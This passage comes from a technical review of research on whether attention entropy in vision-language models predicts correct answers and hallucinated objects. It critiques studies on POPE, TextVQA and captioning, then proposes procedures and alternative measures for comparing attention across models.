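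$$r \approx -\frac{0.0275}{\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3}} \approx -0.06$$

If the entropies are roughly normally distributed, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.54, barely above the chance level of 0.5. So even if image size had no effect on the curve, entropy would be almost useless for deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

### No relationship in three models

*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* tested whether sharp attention makes an answer more trustworthy in LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and PaliGemma, an open VLM from Google. For each layer, it averaged the attention maps over heads and over the words of the answer, rescaled the result to sum to one and computed its entropy. It also counted the separate regions where attention was strongest.

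Across 3,090 questions, the correlation with correctness was −0.012 for entropy (95 per cent confidence interval −0.047 to 0.024) and 0.001 for the number of regions. The study also compared several predictors on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a named object is in a photograph. The table gives the AUROC for each model.

| Predictor | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention entropy and number of regions | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
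| Model's probability for its own answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Classifier trained on hidden states | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

The hidden states are the vectors that each layer passes to the next. The classifier learned from labelled examples which of these vectors go with correct answers, but the attention measures involved no training, so the last row had an advantage over the first.

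Pooling results across models could by itself produce a correlation near zero. Suppose one model is right 60 per cent of the time and has an average entropy of 4 nats, while another is right 80 per cent of the time and has an average of 6, perhaps because it uses more visual tokens. In both models, wrong answers have 0.3 nats more entropy than right ones. If both models answer the same number of questions, the pooled averages are 5.06 nats for right answers and 4.87 for wrong ones. The relationship changes sign because the more accurate model contributes more of the right answers and has higher entropy on both right and wrong answers.

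Pooling cannot explain the POPE results, though, because each of the three figures comes from one model on one benchmark, and all three are at chance. The figures are given to three decimal places, but with 1,000 questions and Qwen2-VL's accuracy of 87 per cent, sampling error alone gives a 95 per cent margin of about 0.05 either way. The results rule out a useful predictor, but they don't rule out an AUROC of 0.54. The pooled interval, which ends at −0.047, only narrowly excludes the correlation of −0.06 estimated from the TextVQA curve. The effects in the two studies may therefore differ very little in size, even though the studies reach opposite conclusions.

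Averaging over heads could also hide a relationship, as it almost hid the difference between the two image models discussed earlier. But it does not explain why these two studies disagree, since the formula in Ge and colleagues also has one attention map per layer, with no separate heads. Averaging over layers might matter more. The Reliability Probe study defines an entropy for each layer but reports a single correlation, without specifying how it combined the layers.

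A further test suggests that the averaged maps contain information about correctness that entropy discards. The researchers trained a neural network to tell right answers from wrong ones using the head-averaged maps from all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5, and it reached an AUROC of 0.725 on POPE. Its input had 18,432 numbers, one for each of 576 patches in each layer, so it could use where attention fell as well as how widely it spread. This score is a fairer comparison with the hidden-state classifier's 0.956, because both classifiers were trained. However, the hidden-state result depends heavily on the layer. A simpler linear classifier on the last layer's hidden state reached only 0.620, lower than the classifier trained on attention maps.

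The result for PaliGemma is also less clear than the study's summary implies. The best combination of attention features explained 8 per cent of the variation in correctness for that model, compared with less than 1 per cent for the other two. The study calls all three values near-random, but 8 per cent corresponds to a correlation of 0.28. The 8 per cent may be lower on new questions, because choosing the best of several combinations inflates it.

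Attention still mattered to the answers. Masking the 30 per cent of patches that received the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 in PaliGemma. Masking the same number of random patches would show how much of this drop comes from losing the most attended patches rather than from losing part of the image. Either way, a model can need the patches it attends to even if the spread of its attention doesn't predict whether it will interpret them correctly.

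The study attributes the null result partly to mismatches between focus and correctness. In about 15 per cent of LLaVA-1.5's failures on POPE, attention was tightly focused on the right object and the answer was still wrong. In about 22 per cent of correct cases, attention was scattered, mostly for questions about the whole scene, such as "Is this a rainy day?" The explanation is plausible, but the example does not fit POPE, the stated source, which asks only whether objects are present.

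Two other cases show why the best entropy depends on the question. In a picture of three baseball players, LLaVA-1.5's attention formed three separate clusters, as counting requires, but the model answered "Four" with a probability of 0.92. PaliGemma, asked whether a dog was wearing a collar, had an attention entropy of 0.321 and wrongly answered no. The study describes this as ideal attention on the dog. If the value is in nats, though, it equals only about 1.4 effective tokens, which is narrow for a dog, and a single patch may have been acting as an attention sink.

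### Higher entropy in correct answers

In *C3PO*, Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues (2026) found a result with the opposite sign to the TextVQA result, but for a different quantity. Their benchmark tests models that take in text, sound, images and video. Some tasks require the model to combine evidence from several inputs. In others the inputs conflict, for example when a voice gives a cause for an accident and the video shows that this cause is wrong.

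They added up the attention going to text, audio and the image separately, then computed the entropy of these three shares in the middle layers. The maximum entropy is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The table shows how much higher the entropy was for correct answers than for incorrect ones.

| Model | Conflicting inputs (bits) | Complementary inputs (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | +0.168 | +0.016 |
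| Gemma-3n-E4B | +0.052 | +0.050 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | +0.053 | +0.090 |

Only the difference of 0.016 has a confidence interval that includes zero. When Mukherjee and colleagues standardised the values within each model and combined the models, the difference was 0.43 standard deviations for conflicting inputs and 0.21 for complementary ones. If the values are normally distributed, these differences correspond to AUROCs of about 0.62 and 0.56. They conclude that a model is more likely to fail if its middle layers commit to one kind of input too early.

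This entropy doesn't measure how attention spreads within an image. A model that puts all its visual attention on one patch gets the same value as one that spreads it over a thousand, provided the image's total share is the same. Because text receives most of the attention, the measure mainly rises when attention moves from text to the other inputs. The entropy is 0.57 bits when text gets 90 per cent of the attention and audio and the image get 5 per cent each, and 0.92 bits when the shares are 80, 10 and 10 per cent. Higher entropy in correct answers is therefore closer to a finding about how much attention the image gets than about how that attention is spread, and attention within the image could still be narrower.

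The timing of the measurement also weakens the evidence linking attention entropy to correctness. The researchers recorded attention while each model described the sound and the image, not while it answered the benchmark question. The values may reflect how a model generally handles an input, but they don't show what it attended to when it answered.

Differences between tasks might also explain part of the result. On conflicting inputs, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B answered 12 per cent of questions correctly when it had video and sound but no image, and 66 per cent when the task added an image. The calculation leaves out video tokens, so without an image it covers only attention to text and audio, and entropy cannot exceed 1 bit. Adding an image raises the limit to 1.58 bits and also makes the task easier. On complementary inputs, adding an image did not make the task easier for this model, and its entropy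 gap was close to zero. The explanation works less well for Gemma-3n-E4B, because its accuracy on complementary inputs was also no higher with an added image, but its gap was 0.050. Mukherjee and colleagues standardised within models, but comparing correct and incorrect answers within the same type of task would be a better test.

### Real and hallucinated words

Most evidence that scattered attention accompanies hallucination comes from image captions. Researchers measure the model's attention when it names an object, then compare the results for objects that are in the picture with those for objects that aren't.

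In *Beyond the Global Scores*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026) built a hallucination detector on this idea. They asked LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL-2.5 to describe 4,000 photographs, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label the objects in each description as real or hallucinated. They trained the detector on 90 per cent of the photographs and tested it on the rest.

Their dispersion score combines two quantities. After averaging the heads, they keep the 10 per cent of patches with the most attention, join neighbouring patches into regions and discard very small regions, which they treat as attention sinks. The attention that remains in these regions is m. They then compute the normalised entropy of the attention on all the other patches, $\hat{H}$, and define the score in each layer as

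$$\text{dispersion} = (1 - m)\,\hat{H}$$

A low score means that compact regions receive much of the attention, that the rest of the attention is concentrated, or both, so the score is not ordinary attention entropy. It also depends on visual attention mass if the weights are not rescaled first. Suppose half of the visual attention falls in compact regions. If the image's share of the total attention rises from 20 to 40 per cent, m rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and the dispersion score falls by a ninth, even though the pattern within the image is unchanged.

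The table compares the score with SVAR, an earlier detector that uses the image's share of attention in the middle layers. The figures are AUROCs for classifiers that Nguyen and colleagues trained on labelled words.

| Features | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion score, all layers | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| SVAR, main comparison | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| SVAR, supplementary test | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
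| SVAR plus dispersion, supplementary test | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

These scores are far above chance, but it is unclear how much dispersion improves prediction beyond attention mass alone. In the main comparison, SVAR does much worse than the dispersion score on two models. In the supplementary test, SVAR does almost as well, and adding dispersion improves it by only 1 to 4 points. The two sets of SVAR results differ by as much as 20 points for the same model family, so the gain over SVAR depends on the test.

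The classifiers also used more information than a single entropy value. For LLaVA-1.5, a classifier given the dispersion scores from all layers reached 0.86, while classifiers given only one of four narrower ranges of layers reached at most 0.72. The pattern across layers therefore predicted hallucinations better than the scores from any one range, and averaging over layers would discard that pattern.

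In their work on attention distraction, Li and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 describe photographs and found that entropy was higher on average for hallucinated words than for real ones (p < 0.01). The distribution of entropy had a single peak for real words, but two peaks and a long tail for hallucinated words. The p-value shows that the averages probably differ, but it doesn't measure how well entropy separates individual words. The two peaks suggest that a sizeable group of hallucinated words may have fairly ordinary entropy, which would limit any detector based on entropy alone.

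Their formula does not rescale the visual weights, which probably makes the difference between hallucinated and other words look smaller. Li and colleagues found that hallucinated words tend to occur where the image receives little attention. Less attention to the image usually lowers the unrescaled sum, but hallucinated words still had the higher sum.

Li and colleagues also measured the average divergence between each head and the averaged map. For rescaled weights, this equals the entropy of the averaged map minus the average entropy of the individual heads. As this divergence grew, hallucinations became more common and output entropy rose for both real and hallucinated words. Part of the signal may therefore come from heads attending to different places. If so, averaging the heads before computing entropy might help to detect hallucinated words.

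Li and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why disagreement between heads should cause errors, but their first theorem does not show that scattered attention causes hallucination. The theorem gives an upper bound on the model's complexity, which is lowest when the heads have equal limits on the size of their weight matrices. Two heads with equal limits can still attend to opposite corners of an image.

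### Position, word type and object size

Neither of the main comparisons matches real and hallucinated words by their position in the caption, which is the most important missing control. Li and colleagues found that the image's share of attention falls over the course of a long caption in every model they tested, and that hallucinated words cluster towards the end. A detector that used only a word's position would therefore do better than chance. An attention measure that changes with position could do so for the same reason, whether or not the model had attended to the object. Reporting the score of a detector that uses position alone, and then the improvement from adding entropy, would show how much of the result depends on position.

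Word type is less of a problem because Nguyen and colleagues exclude words such as "the" and "with" and compare only phrases that name objects. Still, a phrase such as "a white car" includes a colour, and some objects may attract scattered attention whether or not they are present. For example, a table usually fills more of a picture than a fork. Comparing real and hallucinated uses of the same noun would remove this difference between objects.

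Object size can hide a real effect or create a false one, because well-placed attention to a large object can still have high entropy. The dispersion score only partly corrects for this, because it counts at most 10 per cent of patches as compact regions, or about 57 of the 576 patches in LLaVA-1.5. If an object covers a quarter of the picture, more than half of its patches will count as background. Size may also be linked to position in the caption, since real objects that models mention late may be smaller than those they mention early. Measures that group patches by object, such as the segmentation-based entropy described earlier, account for size but not for position.

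### Detecting errors and correcting them

*DICA* intervenes while the model is answering if visual attention entropy rises above 80 per cent of its range. It adjusts the model's representation of the image by contrasting it with the one produced when the model is asked for a description. It also monitors how much the image changes the model's output, and makes a different correction when that influence drops.

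On POPE, the complete method corrected 37.4 per cent of the answers that were originally wrong and spoiled 1.5 per cent of those that were right. Far more answers were right than wrong to begin with, so these rates amount to 4.9 per cent and 1.3 per cent of all answers. The paper presents this result as evidence that its two indicators reliably identify the risk of hallucination. But the figures measure the effects of the correction, not how often entropy rose before right and wrong answers. A correction that rarely harms right answers could give similar results even if it were triggered at random.

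In tests of the method's separate parts, removing the correction that entropy triggers lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on everyday photographs from the COCO collection by 1.3 to 2.7 points, depending on how the questions were chosen. This shows that the correction helps, but showing that entropy is a good trigger would require a comparison with the same correction applied equally often at random moments.

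The relative threshold has the advantage of not depending directly on the number of visual tokens. But if the range comes from the same answer, entropy must exceed 80 per cent of it at least once, at its peak. A rise of 0.1 nats in an answer with steady entropy could then trigger a correction as easily as a rise of 2 nats in one where entropy varies widely.

Li and colleagues also built a correction that adds to the scores of visual tokens that several heads respond to strongly, and reuses visual attention from earlier words. It reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with a hallucinated object from 55.4 to 16.8 per cent. However, the method can increase attention to the image as well as concentrate it, so the result does not show which change reduced the hallucinations.

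### Difficult images as a common cause

A difficult image can produce both high attention entropy and a wrong answer without either causing the other. Suppose half of a benchmark's photographs are simple and half are cluttered. On the simple photographs, the model's entropy averages 5.5 nats and its accuracy is 85 per cent. On the cluttered ones, its entropy averages 6.5 nats and its accuracy is 65 per cent. Within each half, entropy is unrelated to correctness. Higher entropy would still predict lower accuracy across the whole benchmark, but sharpening the model's attention to a cluttered photograph would not make it more accurate.

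The TextVQA result fits this explanation well. Edges and colours are properties of the photograph, and a small label on a shelf full of bottles would be hard to read however a model distributed its attention. Ge and colleagues argue that complexity lowers accuracy by dispersing attention, but if complexity dispersed attention and lowered accuracy separately, entropy would still correlate with complexity and with accuracy.

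Their method, CARVE, provides some evidence on this question. It compares the model's attention for a specific question with its attention when asked for a general description. Patches that gain attention from the question are probably relevant, so CARVE keeps those areas, masks the rest, and enlarges what remains before asking the question again. In a test on 500 TextVQA questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored as follows:

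| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original model | 75.0 |
| Change the attention weights, keep the picture | 77.1 |
| Mask the picture using attention for the question only | 78.6 |
| Mask the picture using the comparison (CARVE) | 82.0 |

Masking parts of the picture gained up to 7 points, while changing the attention weights gained 2.1, or about ten questions, which could be chance. If dispersed attention were the main obstacle, correcting it directly would probably have helped more than masking. The results suggest that clutter and small text also cause trouble in other ways, although this method of changing the attention weights may just have been poor.

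CARVE also failed in a case where the model needed the wider scene. On a question from BLINK's Relative Depth task, which *LaViT* also used, the method found both marked points correctly but masked the ground between them. This tighter focus on the objects in the question removed information the model needed to compare them, and the model judged the depth wrongly.

If clutter in a picture raises both attention entropy and the error rate, entropy will predict some errors and can be a useful warning. But counting edges takes less computation than recording attention and doesn't require access to the model's internals. Entropy is worth using only if it improves a prediction that already accounts for the picture's complexity.

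Comparing answers about the same image would separate the explanations better. TextVQA's 5,000 test questions cover 3,166 images, so many images have more than one question. If wrong answers had higher entropy than right answers about the same image, the image's overall difficulty could not explain the gap, though one question might still concern smaller text than another. Captions allow a similar test, because the same caption often mentions both a real and a hallucinated object. Pooling words from thousands of captions mixes differences between words with differences between images.

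### Which differences explain the conflict?

The studies agree more closely when the model, benchmark and method are similar. On POPE, the Reliability Probe study trained a classifier on LLaVA-1.5's attention maps that had an AUROC of 0.725. The detector from Nguyen and colleagues reached 0.75 on the same model and benchmark, using an additional feature that compares the object's name with each patch. Both scores are well above chance and well below the results for captions. The gap between AUROCs of about 0.50 and 0.86 or more is therefore partly due to differences in method and task, since the lower score came from an untrained summary on yes-or-no questions and the higher ones from a trained classifier on captions.

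The word at which researchers measure attention probably matters too. A model writing a caption has to decide whether the image contains a dog around when it writes "dog", but a model answering "yes" to a question about a dog may have already gathered the evidence at earlier words. In an earlier experiment, blocking the answer word's direct attention to an object made almost no difference, even when the answer depended on that object. The spread of attention might therefore help predict correctness at "dog" but not at "yes". Researchers could test this by measuring attention at the object's name in the POPE question, provided the image comes before the question.

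Tasks also differ in how much of the image a model needs to attend to. Reading a label requires a small region, counting players requires several, and judging the weather may require the whole picture. Lower entropy could therefore accompany higher accuracy in TextVQA but lower accuracy on questions about scenes. The 3,090 questions in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* do not appear to include any from TextVQA, so its null result does not directly contradict Ge and colleagues.

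The choice of layer may explain some of the remaining conflict between results, since hallucinated words in Shikra had higher entropy in some layers and lower entropy in others. But no study has compared the same layers across TextVQA, POPE and captions. It is also unknown whether the TextVQA curve would hold with a fixed number of tokens, or how much of the success with captions would remain after matching words by position. Nor is it clear why PaliGemma's attention features did better in one test than its entropy and region count did on POPE.

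## How can two models be compared fairly?

Comparing attention entropy between two models is harder than tracking it within one, because the models can differ in token count, score scale and attention sinks all at once. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* makes such a comparison and also includes tests that don't depend on entropy.

### A comparison of five models

The study concerns in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without further training. Each prompt contained captioned example photographs, followed by a new photograph for the model to caption. The researchers chose examples from COCO whose images looked most like the new one, and scored the generated captions with CIDEr-D, which measures their similarity to captions written by people.

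One study tested seven models and analysed attention in five: InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave and two versions of Idefics2, Hugging Face's open 8-billion-parameter model, from before and after instruction tuning. Entropy was highest in the lowest layers, fell sharply, rose and fell again in the middle layers, and rose once more near the end. This pattern changed little when the prompts included more examples. The main exception was Idefics2 before instruction tuning, which had higher entropy in its last layers when the prompt had one example or none. It also wrote its worst captions with those prompts.

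The researchers concluded that attention is diffuse in the early layers of every model. They also concluded from the captioning tests and attention totals that the models rely mainly on the example captions, make little use of the example images, and may use the examples less after instruction tuning.

### What the entropy curves can support

The models use very different numbers of visual tokens. According to *Lost in Embeddings* (2025), LLaVA's connecting module keeps one vector per patch, while Idefics2's condenses each image into a fixed number of vectors. Idefics2 has two rows below because it can also split an image into crops. The last column assumes 25 text tokens per image.

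| Model | Visual tokens per image | Visual tokens with five examples | log of that number (nats) | Visual share of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 32 | 192 | 5.26 | 56% |
| Idefics2, whole images | 64 | 384 | 5.95 | 72% |
| Idefics2, split images | 320 | 1,920 | 7.56 | 93% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 576 | 3,456 | 8.15 | 96% |

The study averages entropy over every query position, so these differences also change which tokens' attention it measures. Nearly all the queries in LLaVA-1.5 are visual tokens, while almost half of those in InstructBLIP are words. Neither average isolates attention from the caption the model is writing.

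For its published curves, the study then applies min-max scaling to the layers' entropies, so the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. If each curve is scaled separately, this cancels the study's division by the squared prompt length, but it also hides the entropy's level and range. A model whose entropy falls from 6.0 to 5.9 nats can have the same curve as one whose entropy falls from 6.0 to 1.0. The stable shape therefore does not show that attention stayed equally focused as prompts grew longer.

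Scaling can also make a layer appear to change when it hasn't. Entropies of 5, 2 and 3 nats in three layers scale to 1, 0 and 0.33, while entropies of 4, 2 and 3 nats scale to 1, 0 and 0.5. The last layer looks more diffuse in the second case, although only the first layer changed. The high final-layer entropy in the untuned Idefics2 could be a result of scaling, so its link to poor captions is uncertain.

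Averaging over prompts adds another problem, because captions vary in length and the same position may hold part of an image in one prompt and a word in another. The curves therefore describe only each model's averaged attention map, which is broadest in the early layers. We can't use them to rank the models by focus, or to tell whether individual heads in those layers attend broadly or merely attend to different places.

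### What the black images add

The captioning tests give better evidence about the example images. In one, the researchers replaced those images with black ones and kept the captions. Most models scored about the same, and InstructBLIP improved on two of the three benchmarks. A black image takes up the same positions in the prompt as the original, so a change in prompt length or format cannot explain the result.

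Another test removed the example images. The untuned Idefics2 and one version of InstructBLIP then did much worse, especially with few examples, while the LLaVA models did better. Idefics2 did about as well with black images as with the real ones, so its drop probably came from losing the familiar alternation of images and text rather than the content of the pictures.

The black images also show that attention totals can be misleading. In its middle and final layers, InstructBLIP gave most of its attention to the images and largely ignored the example captions, yet it performed no worse when the example images were black. The researchers found no substantial difference in how attention was distributed over the parts of the prompt when black images replaced the originals.

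It therefore still holds that these models made little use of the example images, but only for this task. The examples resembled the new image, so their captions often nearly described it. A fairer test of whether the models can learn from example images would use captions that mean nothing without the images, such as invented names for unfamiliar shapes. The new image stayed visible throughout, so the tests don't show that the models ignored images in general.

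The study's comparison of training data is less reliable. Models trained on documents that mix images and text did better with more examples, while models trained on single image-caption pairs did worse. LLaVA-1.5, in the second group, scored zero with eight or more examples. But nine images take up 5,184 tokens in LLaVA-1.5, and its language model has room for only 4,096, so it probably scored zero because the prompt was too long. InstructBLIP's decline needs another explanation, since nine images take up only 288 tokens in that model.

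### Idefics2 before and after tuning

The fairest comparison is between the two versions of Idefics2 because they share an architecture. Instruction tuning improved captions when the prompt had no examples, but with many examples, the tuned version scored about 20 points lower than the untuned one. After its first layer, the tuned version also seemed to ignore the middle of the prompt. Both findings fit the conclusion that tuning made the model rely less on examples.

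Even this pair may differ in token count. *What matters when building vision-language models?* (2024), which introduced Idefics2, describes a setting that cuts an image into four crops and adds them to the original, raising the number of visual tokens from 64 to 320. According to Hugging Face's model card, *idefics2 8b*, the developers trained only the tuned version with this setting. One of them explained in *add brief explanation of do_image_splitting to model card?* that splitting is on by default. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* advises turning it off for models trained without it.

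The study does not report its splitting setting. If the researchers followed the documentation and left splitting on for the tuned version, that version had five times as many visual tokens and an entropy ceiling 1.61 nats higher. With 16 examples, its prompt would have contained 5,440 visual tokens instead of 1,088. Pretraining used sequences of at most 2,048 tokens, so long prompts might also explain part of the lower caption scores. Running both versions without splitting would remove the difference in token count.

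The setting also allows a direct test of how token count affects entropy. With the same weights, the tuned model scored 76.8 per cent on MMBench with 64 tokens and 76.7 per cent with 320. Its TextVQA score rose from 70.4 to 73.0 per cent, because splitting helps with small text. If its entropy on MMBench rose by a nat or more from 64 to 320 tokens, that rise would be almost unrelated to accuracy.

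### A procedure for comparing models

1. Give both models the same images and wording, and measure attention from the same point, such as the last word of the question. Different words attend to different things, so the comparison would otherwise mix differences between words with differences between models.
2. Match the number of visual tokens, or vary it within each model and plot the results, because the entropy ceiling rises with the number of tokens.
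3. Compute entropy separately for each head, layer and image, and average only afterwards. Averaging the weights first counts disagreement between heads as diffuse attention.
4. Report H, N, the deficit and the visual attention mass together, because no single correction suits every kind of extra token and entropy hides how much attention the image gets.
5. Report the results with and without attention sinks, since a single sink can lower entropy even when a head spreads the rest of its attention widely.
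6. Compare each model with itself, using a generic prompt or a blank image of the same size. This removes much of the attention pattern that appears whatever the question or picture.
7. Mask the most attended patches and check whether the answer changes more than when the same number of random patches is masked. Attention alone does not show what an answer depends on.

Fast attention kernels such as FlashAttention can't return the attention weights because they compute a layer's output in small blocks and never store the full set. To record the weights, researchers have to switch to a slower standard implementation or recompute them from the queries and keys. For a model with 1,024 heads and a prompt of 3,500 tokens, all the weights would fill about 25 gigabytes at two bytes each. The weights for one query position need only about 7 megabytes.

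Comparing each model's entropy on a specific question with its own entropy on a generic prompt can change which model seems more focused. Suppose model A has an entropy of 5.0 nats for the question and 5.6 for "Describe this image", while model B has 4.2 and 4.3. B has lower entropy on the question, but the question lowers A's entropy by 0.6 nats and B's by only 0.1. CARVE uses a similar contrast with a generic prompt to find relevant patches. Using a generic prompt as a baseline doesn't remove differences in score scale, because the same relative shift in attention scores can change entropy more when the scores are larger.

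*Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) shows why the masking step needs random regions as a control. Masking the regions that its model attended to most lowered accuracy from 83.8 to 36.5 per cent on V-star, a benchmark about small details in large pictures. Masking the same number of random regions lowered it only to 77.7 per cent. This smaller drop rules out the possibility that accuracy fell in the first test because the model needs most of the picture.

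Researchers can also leave the picture intact and block attention to chosen tokens. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that the softmax then shares the blocked attention among the remaining tokens, and that a drop in accuracy does not prove the model normally uses the blocked route. The paper therefore also replaces the internal states of image tokens with those from a different input and checks how the answer changes.

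The choice of question also matters. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026), blocking attention to an object's tokens made models much worse at locating the object but hardly affected their ability to name its class. Someone who compared models only on naming might conclude that attention to the object was unimportant.

### Gini coefficient and Rényi entropy

Other measures of concentration can show whether a result depends on the choice of entropy. The Gini coefficient averages the differences between all pairs of weights:

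$$G = \frac{1}{2N} \sum_{i,j} |p_i - p_j|$$

Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, checked 15 measures against six criteria, and only the Gini coefficient met them all. One criterion is that duplicating every item leaves the measure unchanged, which corresponds to splitting each patch into equal parts. Another is that adding items with zero weight raises the measure, which corresponds to adding background that a head ignores. The entropy deficit was not among the 15, but it also meets all six. The Gini coefficient is therefore a useful second measure, but these criteria are not a reason to prefer it.

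For the normally distributed scores used earlier, with σ = 1.5, the Gini coefficient is about 0.71 at any large token count N, while normalised entropy rises with N. The Gini coefficient therefore corrects for token count in this case, but not for score scale, since doubling the scores raises it to about 0.97.

The Gini coefficient also changes little when attention is highly concentrated. Among 576 tokens, it is 0.998 if one token gets all the attention and 0.983 if ten share it equally, although the entropies are 0 and 2.30 nats. Both measures should use the same attention weights. Qian and colleagues computed entropy separately for each answer token, but averaged attention over the question and answer before computing the Gini coefficient, so a difference between their two results could come from the averaging.

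Rényi entropy has an adjustable order α, which controls how much the largest weights count:

$$H_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha} \log \sum_i p_i^{\alpha}$$

As α approaches 1, this becomes ordinary Shannon entropy. The higher the order, the more the large weights influence the result. The two four-patch examples both had a Shannon entropy of about 0.94 nats, but their order-2 entropies differ: 0.65 nats for weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and 0.83 nats for weights of 0.466, 0.466, 0.034 and 0.034.

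Order-2 entropy is more sensitive than Shannon entropy to large weights, so it is also more sensitive to sinks. For the head described earlier, which places 90 per cent of its visual attention on a sink, Shannon entropy is 0.79 nats and order-2 entropy is 0.21 nats.

Averaging heads before computing entropy can raise Shannon entropy while lowering order-2 entropy. For the earlier pair of a broad head on 100 tokens and a narrow head on one other token, averaging the rescaled maps raises Shannon entropy from 2.30 to 3.00 nats but lowers order-2 entropy from 2.30 to 1.38. The proof that averaging never lowers Shannon entropy does not extend to order 2, which is another reason to compute entropy for each head first.

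Researchers haven't settled which order of Rényi entropy to use. Aizawa and Igaue (2026), in *Rényi Attention Entropy for Patch Pruning*, removed patches with high attention entropy from image classifiers. The best order changed with the dataset, the model and the share of patches kept. On photographs of aircraft, a small classifier using order 2 reached 67.5 per cent accuracy with 80 per cent of the patches kept, but 80.0 per cent accuracy with only 40 per cent kept. This erratic pattern suggests that chance differences between training runs affected the ranking. Choosing an order before seeing the results, and reporting Shannon entropy beside it, would prevent researchers from picking whichever order favours their model.

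### Attention inside the object

Where people have marked an object O in the image, its share of the visual attention is a simple measure of location:

$$S_O = \sum_{i \in O} p_i, \qquad \text{lift} = \frac{S_O}{|O|/N}$$

The lift divides this share by the object's share of the visual tokens. If an object covers 10 per cent of the tokens and receives 20 per cent of the attention, its lift is 2. An object that covers 40 per cent of the tokens and receives 50 per cent of the attention has a lift of only 1.25, despite its larger share of the attention. Adding background that the head ignores leaves $S_O$ unchanged but increases the lift, so a comparison should use the same framing for both models.

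These measures require visual tokens that correspond to places in the image. LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL have such tokens, but InstructBLIP and Idefics2 condense the image into vectors that can each combine information from the whole picture. It is therefore hard to compare where the two versions of Idefics2 attend in the image, although their entropy is easy to compare.

Even with a suitable model, the marked object may not contain all the tokens that matter. *Where To Look?* (2026) measured how strongly individual visual tokens affect a model's output and found that the influential ones did not consistently lie on the object. Earlier layers may have moved information about the object to those tokens, or the model may have relied on the surroundings. A low share of attention inside the object therefore does not prove that the model missed the evidence.

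### Maps from gradients

A gradient map estimates how much each visual token influences the output instead of how much attention it receives. Gröpl, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Gradient Grounding*, start from the output entropy E of the next word. If $z_i$ is the vector for visual token i as it enters the language model, the token's score is

$$s_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial E}{\partial z_i} \right\rVert_2$$

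A high score means a small change to the token would change the model's uncertainty a lot. The calculation doesn't use attention weights, so it also works for models in which most layers have none.

Gröpl and colleagues compared their regions with boxes that people had drawn around the relevant part of TextVQA images. The overlap, which is the shared area divided by the total area the two regions cover, was 0.29, against 0.14 for ViCrop, an earlier method that uses attention. This is a clear improvement, but the regions are still far from an exact match.

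They also cropped the highlighted regions and gave them to the model as extra images. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose from 73.3 to 86.9 per cent on V-star but fell from 61.0 to 59.5 per cent on GQA, a benchmark of more general questions. The crops give the model a closer view, so the gain on V-star reflects both the map and the added detail.

Gradient maps share some of the choices that complicate attention maps, such as which layer to use. With LLaVA-1.6, taking gradients at layer 20 instead of the last layer raised accuracy on V-star from 73.3 to 78.0 per cent but lowered it on DocVQA, a benchmark about documents, from 65.1 to 62.7. One round of the method takes about two seconds per question, compared with half a second for an ordinary answer.

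A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, so testing the effect of removing a region still requires masking. When a model is almost certain of its next word, the gradient of its output entropy is close to zero, and a map of these gradients may be mostly noise. The size of the gradients also depends on the scale of each model's vectors, so it is safer to compare where two maps peak than to compare their raw values.

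### More attention or better-aimed attention

A model may attend more to the relevant region only because it attends more to the whole image. *Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) separates these two changes in a task with two pictures. The first picture has one marked point and the second has four candidates, and the model must choose the candidate that matches the marked point, such as the same part of another animal.

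Zhang identified 32 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B that carry information from the first picture to the second. Zhang measured how much attention each candidate's tokens gave to the marked point, then compared the correct candidate with the wrong ones. The table shows the results before training, after training only these heads, and after training small additions to every attention layer.

| | Before training | Only the 32 heads | All attention layers |
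|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 43.0 | 71.2 | 79.2 |
| Correct candidate's total attention to the first picture | 0.199 | 0.437 | 0.535 |
| Attention to the marked point, correct minus wrong | 0.011 | 0.043 | 0.077 |
| Attention to the marked point, correct divided by wrong | 1.30 | 1.86 | 3.04 |
| Share of that total on the marked point, correct candidate | 0.238 | 0.209 | 0.208 |
| Share of that total on the marked point, wrong candidates | 0.198 | 0.123 | 0.072 |

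If training had only doubled every candidate's attention to the first picture, the difference in the third row would have doubled even though the attention was no better targeted. The ratio in the fourth row would have stayed the same. Because the ratio rose, training must have done more than increase the total attention to that picture.

The ratio could still rise if only the correct candidate attended more to the first picture, but the shares in the last two rows exclude that effect. The correct candidate's share on the marked point fell slightly, so that candidate alone would suggest that training had not improved the aim. The improvement came from the wrong candidates, which attended less to a point they did not match.

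Zhang also tested whether the location of this attention matters when its amount stays fixed. Shuffling these heads' attention among the tokens of the first picture leaves the attention mass and entropy over that picture unchanged. In the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B, this shuffling lowered accuracy by 18 points on a task with copied shapes and by 32 points on matching points between two views of the same scene. Similar changes to other sets of heads lowered accuracy by less than 4 points. Shuffling had little effect on the harder task in the table, which suggests that the model made little use of these heads for that task before training.

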